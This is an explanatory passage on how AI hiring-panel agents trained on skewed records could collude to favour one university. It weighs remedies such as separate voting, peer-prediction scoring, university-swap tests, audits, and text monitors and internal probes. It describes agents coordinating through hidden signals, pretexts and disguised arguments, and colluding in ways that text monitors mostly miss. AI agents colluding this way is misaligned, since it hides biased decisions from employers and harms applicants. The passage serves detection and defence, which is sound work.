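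Suppose that each half of the evidence alone points to the better applicant 70% of the time, that the two halves err independently, and that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve. An ideal judge who weighed both halves would be right 77% of the time. Two agents who each see one half and vote separately agree in 58% of pairs (49% right and 9% wrong) and split in the other 42%. If a coin flip settles the splits, the panel is right 70% of the time, so separating the agents lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points.

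The employer can get those points back by sending every split to a person who reads the whole file. When both halves favour the same applicant, weighing them together can't change the answer, so only the splits need a second look. That still means reading 42% of the files. An option that takes less work is to have each agent give each applicant a numerical score for its own half, and have a simple program add the scores. The education agent can still award extra points for Northfield, but it can't influence its partner's score, and the employer can find the extra points by comparing scores across universities.

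HiddenBench showed that real discussions also pool information much worse than an ideal judge would, so the actual loss from ending them may be less than 7 points.

Having agents vote separately works badly when they are rewarded for unanimity, because agents that can't talk have even more reason to pick whichever applicant is listed first. Showing each agent the two applicants in its own random order would help, since agents that pick the first one would then agree only half the time. They could still agree by choosing the surname that comes first in the alphabet, so the employer should remove the names too.

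Some panels will still need discussion. Nakamura and colleagues tested two safeguards in simulated workplaces, auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims. Both significantly reduced collusion. In their persuasion tests, colluding agents did best with false claims that others couldn't easily check. On a hiring panel, a program could check a claim of "stronger coursework" against the academic record. This would catch a false claim, but not a true reason that the education agent mentions only when it helps Northfield.

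### Using differently trained models

A work-history agent from another company may not share the education agent's bias, in which case a hint about Northfield gives it no reason to change its vote. It may also misread the hint, as models from different companies did when they had to guess each other's meaning in Cat & Dog.

The first of these protections depends on the agents having different biases, and using models from different manufacturers doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two agents can both see the university, and each wrongly favours Northfield in 20% of pairs. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 4% of pairs. If the same prejudice causes all the errors, both will be wrong in 20%, and the second agent adds no protection. Fine-tuning both models on the employer's skewed records would make their errors overlap more. Some prejudices are common even without that fine-tuning,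 such as the shift against older applicants in models from eight of ten companies.

An employer should test each model alone for the bias before pairing them. Models on a mixed panel may also misunderstand each other's legitimate messages. Pairing a biased model with an unbiased one does not protect against pretexts if a unanimity reward still encourages the unbiased model to follow any clear recommendation.

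### Peer prediction

When checked cases are too expensive, an employer can still improve on output agreement, which pays people simply for matching. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, consider hospitals that sell their opinions on medical images when nobody knows the true diagnosis. They use a form of peer prediction that pays two raters for agreeing on the same case and deducts their agreement across different cases:

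$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(a_i = b_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}(a_i = b_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two raters' answers on case $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The second part measures how often the raters would match if someone shuffled one rater's answers.

The two raters from the earlier example call applicants "good" or "weak". Half of their honest impressions are favourable, and their impressions match 80% of the time. Suppose also that half of the applicants went to Northfield.

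| What the raters do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement across cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One is honest, one always says "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "good" for Northfield graduates only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always saying "good" earned the most under output agreement, but it earns nothing under the new rule, because raters who do it agree as often on different applicants as on the same one. The rule also works when 90% of impressions are favourable and a rater with an unfavourable impression is matched by the other rater only 40% of the time. Honest raters then agree 88% of the time on the same applicant and 82% of the time on different applicants, for a score of 0.06. This score is small, but a rater who switches to always saying "good" gets zero.

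If both raters swap the labels, calling every good applicant weak and every weak one good, they still score exactly as much as honest raters. Checking a few cases would expose this. The rule also assumes that the cases look alike in advance and that each rater receives them in a separate random order. Otherwise, both raters could coordinate by saying "good" on every odd-numbered case.

The serious problem is in the last row of the table, where raters who can both see the university and judge only by it earn more than honest raters. The formula rewards two raters for responding to the same feature of a case, whether that is merit, a university or the first letter of a surname. So it removes the gain from giving the same answer every time, but not the gain from a convention that depends on a visible detail.

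On the hiring panel, only the education agent sees the university. If it votes for Northfield while its partner votes on merit, their votes are unrelated and they score zero. If they can exchange messages, a hidden signal that the partner always understands raises the score to 0.5, before any penalty. An honest discussion that always ends in agreement also scores 0.5, so peer prediction can't replace separate voting. If the agents could exchange messages, peer prediction would even remove the main alternative to the hidden signal, which was always picking the first applicant.

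With separate votes and the same two halves of the file as before, honest agents would agree 58% of the time and score 0.08. The incentive is weak, but it favours honesty over any constant answer.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions while several others, built on different base models, marked each answer correct or incorrect.

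For each pair of markers, their reward multiplies the number of times both write "correct" by the number of times both write "incorrect", then subtracts the product of the two counts of disagreement. If two markers agree on "correct" four times and on "incorrect" four times, and disagree once each way, the result is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one of them always writes "correct", each product contains a zero and the result is 0. The full reward multiplies the results from two batches of questions, which keeps it from going negative on average.

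Chen and colleagues prove that honest marking is each marker's best strategy, whatever the others do, and report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. However, the proof assumes that each marker bases its report on its own private judgement. Two markers that both relied on a visible feature, such as the length of the answer, could agree on five of each and get 25. The system also passes the markers' majority verdict back to the answering model, so a misconception that most of them share will reach that model.

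*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) handles longer answers with a separate scoring model. The model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer doubles the probability from 10% to 20%, it earns about 0.69, and if a misleading answer halves the probability, it loses the same amount.

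They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. A weak scorer may help because it can't answer the question on its own, so its predictions depend more on whether the answer it reads is honest.

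The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A choice between two job applicants has no worked solution to check, so the mathematics figure is probably a poor guide to hiring.

Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. In one test with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter scorer rewarded the deceivers once they made up half the group. A 360-million-parameter scorer did better, giving mixed results only when three of the four were deceiving. A panel of two agents with the same bias has no honest participant to compare them with.

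The researchers also show that a large, varied pool can preserve the incentive when participants hold different beliefs. But for a yes-or-no vote where the theorem's two measures of variation add up to 1, the proof requires more than 600 participants and as many scoring models to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. Smaller pools may work in practice.

A more basic limit is that peer prediction rewards agents for reporting what they believe, even when those beliefs are biased. An agent that has learned to rate Northfield graduates more highly is reporting honestly when it favors them.

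### Changing only the university

None of these remedies is certain to work, so the employer also needs a test. The most useful test is to change only the university.

One test for hidden signals uses two applicants, Ana and Ben, and two versions of the education agent's file. In one version, Ana went to Northfield and Ben went to another university. In the other, their universities are swapped. The work-history agent gets the same file both times. The tester runs the panel many times with each version and counts how often the work-history agent votes for Ana. If it votes for her in 70% of runs when she is a Northfield graduate and 40% when she isn't, the university has raised her share of its votes by 30 percentage points, although that agent never saw where she studied.

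*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) explains why such a narrow change matters. A difference between two groups of agents can reveal a cause only if the groups differ in nothing but that cause and what the agents write as a result.

The employer needs about 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point shift, and nearly 1,600 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point shift. It should spread the runs over many pairs of applicants, because one pair may be unusual.

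Two further versions help explain a shift. The first removes the messages. The second keeps the messages but uses fresh copies of both agents, fine-tuned on records in which the university does not affect the decision.

| Vote moves with messages | Vote moves without messages | Vote moves after unbiased training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The messages carry the learned bias, through open discussion, a pretext or a hidden signal |
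| Yes | No | Yes | The messages carry the university's influence for another reason, such as a preference from before fine-tuning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | The university reaches the work-history agent by another route, such as a shared folder, or the test has a fault |
| No | No | No | The effect is absent or too small to detect, or a habit such as picking the first applicant hides it |

Even the first row does not prove that there is a hidden signal, since a pretext produces the same pattern. Replacing the education agent's messages with its bare recommendation, "Ana" or "Ben", would help narrow down the cause. If the full messages move the vote by 30 points and the recommendation alone moves it by 25, simple deference explains most of the shift, and the remaining 5 points could come from arguments, hints or both. Giving the original messages to a model that never saw the skewed records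 would help separate the effect of arguments from that of hints.

The test can miss a bias. An average can hide opposite effects, for example if Northfield helps engineers by 20 points and harms salespeople by 20. Changing the university's name may leave other clues in place, such as a scholarship that only Northfield awards. It may also create an impossible file, in which someone studied a subject their university doesn't teach. Agents may behave differently if a file looks like a test. And if the deployed agents remember earlier cases, they may have learned to understand each other in ways fresh copies haven't, so the employer should test them with their memories intact.

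### Measuring the damage

The swap test shows whether the university affects the vote, but not whether the panel chooses worse people because of it. To find out, the employer can use the kind of audit Nakamura and colleagues propose, which compares the panel's results with those of the same system in normal operation.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% correct choices, the employer needs about 1,400 checked pairs in each condition. The swap test needs a similar number of runs to detect a 5-point shift, but it can reuse the same applicants, and nobody has to know which applicant was better.

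Each test can also detect a problem that the other misses. If a hidden signal only decides between equally good applicants, the panel loses no accuracy, so only the swap test can detect the bias. If the agents always pick the first applicant, the swap test finds nothing, but the audit shows that the panel is choosing badly.

The audit by Nakamura and colleagues assumes the investigator already knows which agents might be colluding, which is easy on a panel of two. But their tasks have an explicit, immediately available score, while an employer may wait a year to learn whether someone was a good hire.

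### Catching collusion as it happens

Rerunning a panel shows how it tends to behave, while monitors are meant to detect collusion in a single conversation. Some monitors read the messages, and others use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally while it writes.

Mohsin and Rahman tested both kinds on 2,900 simulated committee discussions. In 1,000 of them, they had secretly told some members to steer the group towards the option that the evidence didn't support. They set each monitor to raise a false alarm in 1% of the other discussions, then measured how many attempts it caught before the vote:

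| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which option each member argued for in public | 5% |
| Language models reading the conversation | 10% to 25% |
| Classifiers trained on the agents' words | 18% to 20% |
| Probe trained on colluders and several kinds of innocent agent | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

Text monitors did badly partly because there was little to read. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote.

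The 86% overstates how well the probe detects a decision to collude, because the probe had mostly learned to recognise the secret instruction. The researchers included agents that had received the same instruction but refused it, and the probe separated them from the colluders perfectly. When the researchers removed the instructions from the text and ran the probe again, it ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probe that caught 45% is the better guide to detecting a decision to collude.

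The hiring agents' bias towards Northfield comes from training, not from an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman came closer to this by fine-tuning some agents to collude and leaving that goal out of every prompt. The first probe ranked those agents above harmless fine-tuned ones 99.5% of the time. But at its original threshold, it also raised false alarms in 21% of the groups with harmless fine-tuning and 28% of the groups with no fine-tuning. The second probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected the style of the training examples as well as the goal.

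Rose and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they tested their probes in new situations. On unfamiliar types of task, their best method caught 38% of colluding groups at 1% false alarms. Results were much better on a card game in which one player used ordinary table talk to tell another about the cards. This was the closest of these tests to a hidden signal. One method caught every colluding group without a false alarm, while Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with some examples as a guide, caught 11 of 20. However, the game had only 20 honest runs, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The players had also agreed on their signals in advance, as instructed.

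The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a task where pairs of agents sometimes approved work they couldn't verify, three of the five methods by Rose and colleagues did no better than guessing. The best method ranked a colluding case above an honest one 73% of the time. Reading the agents' reasons would hardly have helped, because the agents mentioned the collusion in only 2 of the 229 colluding cases. Some of those cases may have been poor judgement instead of collusion. On a related set of conversations, Mohsin and Rahman's probe was no better than guessing, but a simple word count ranked the cases correctly 89% of the time because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

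Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when collusion is rare. Suppose an employer runs 10,000 panels and 100 of them collude. A monitor that catches 45% of the colluding panels would flag 45 of them along with 99 honest panels, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false. It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by running the panel again with the universities swapped than by rejecting its decision.
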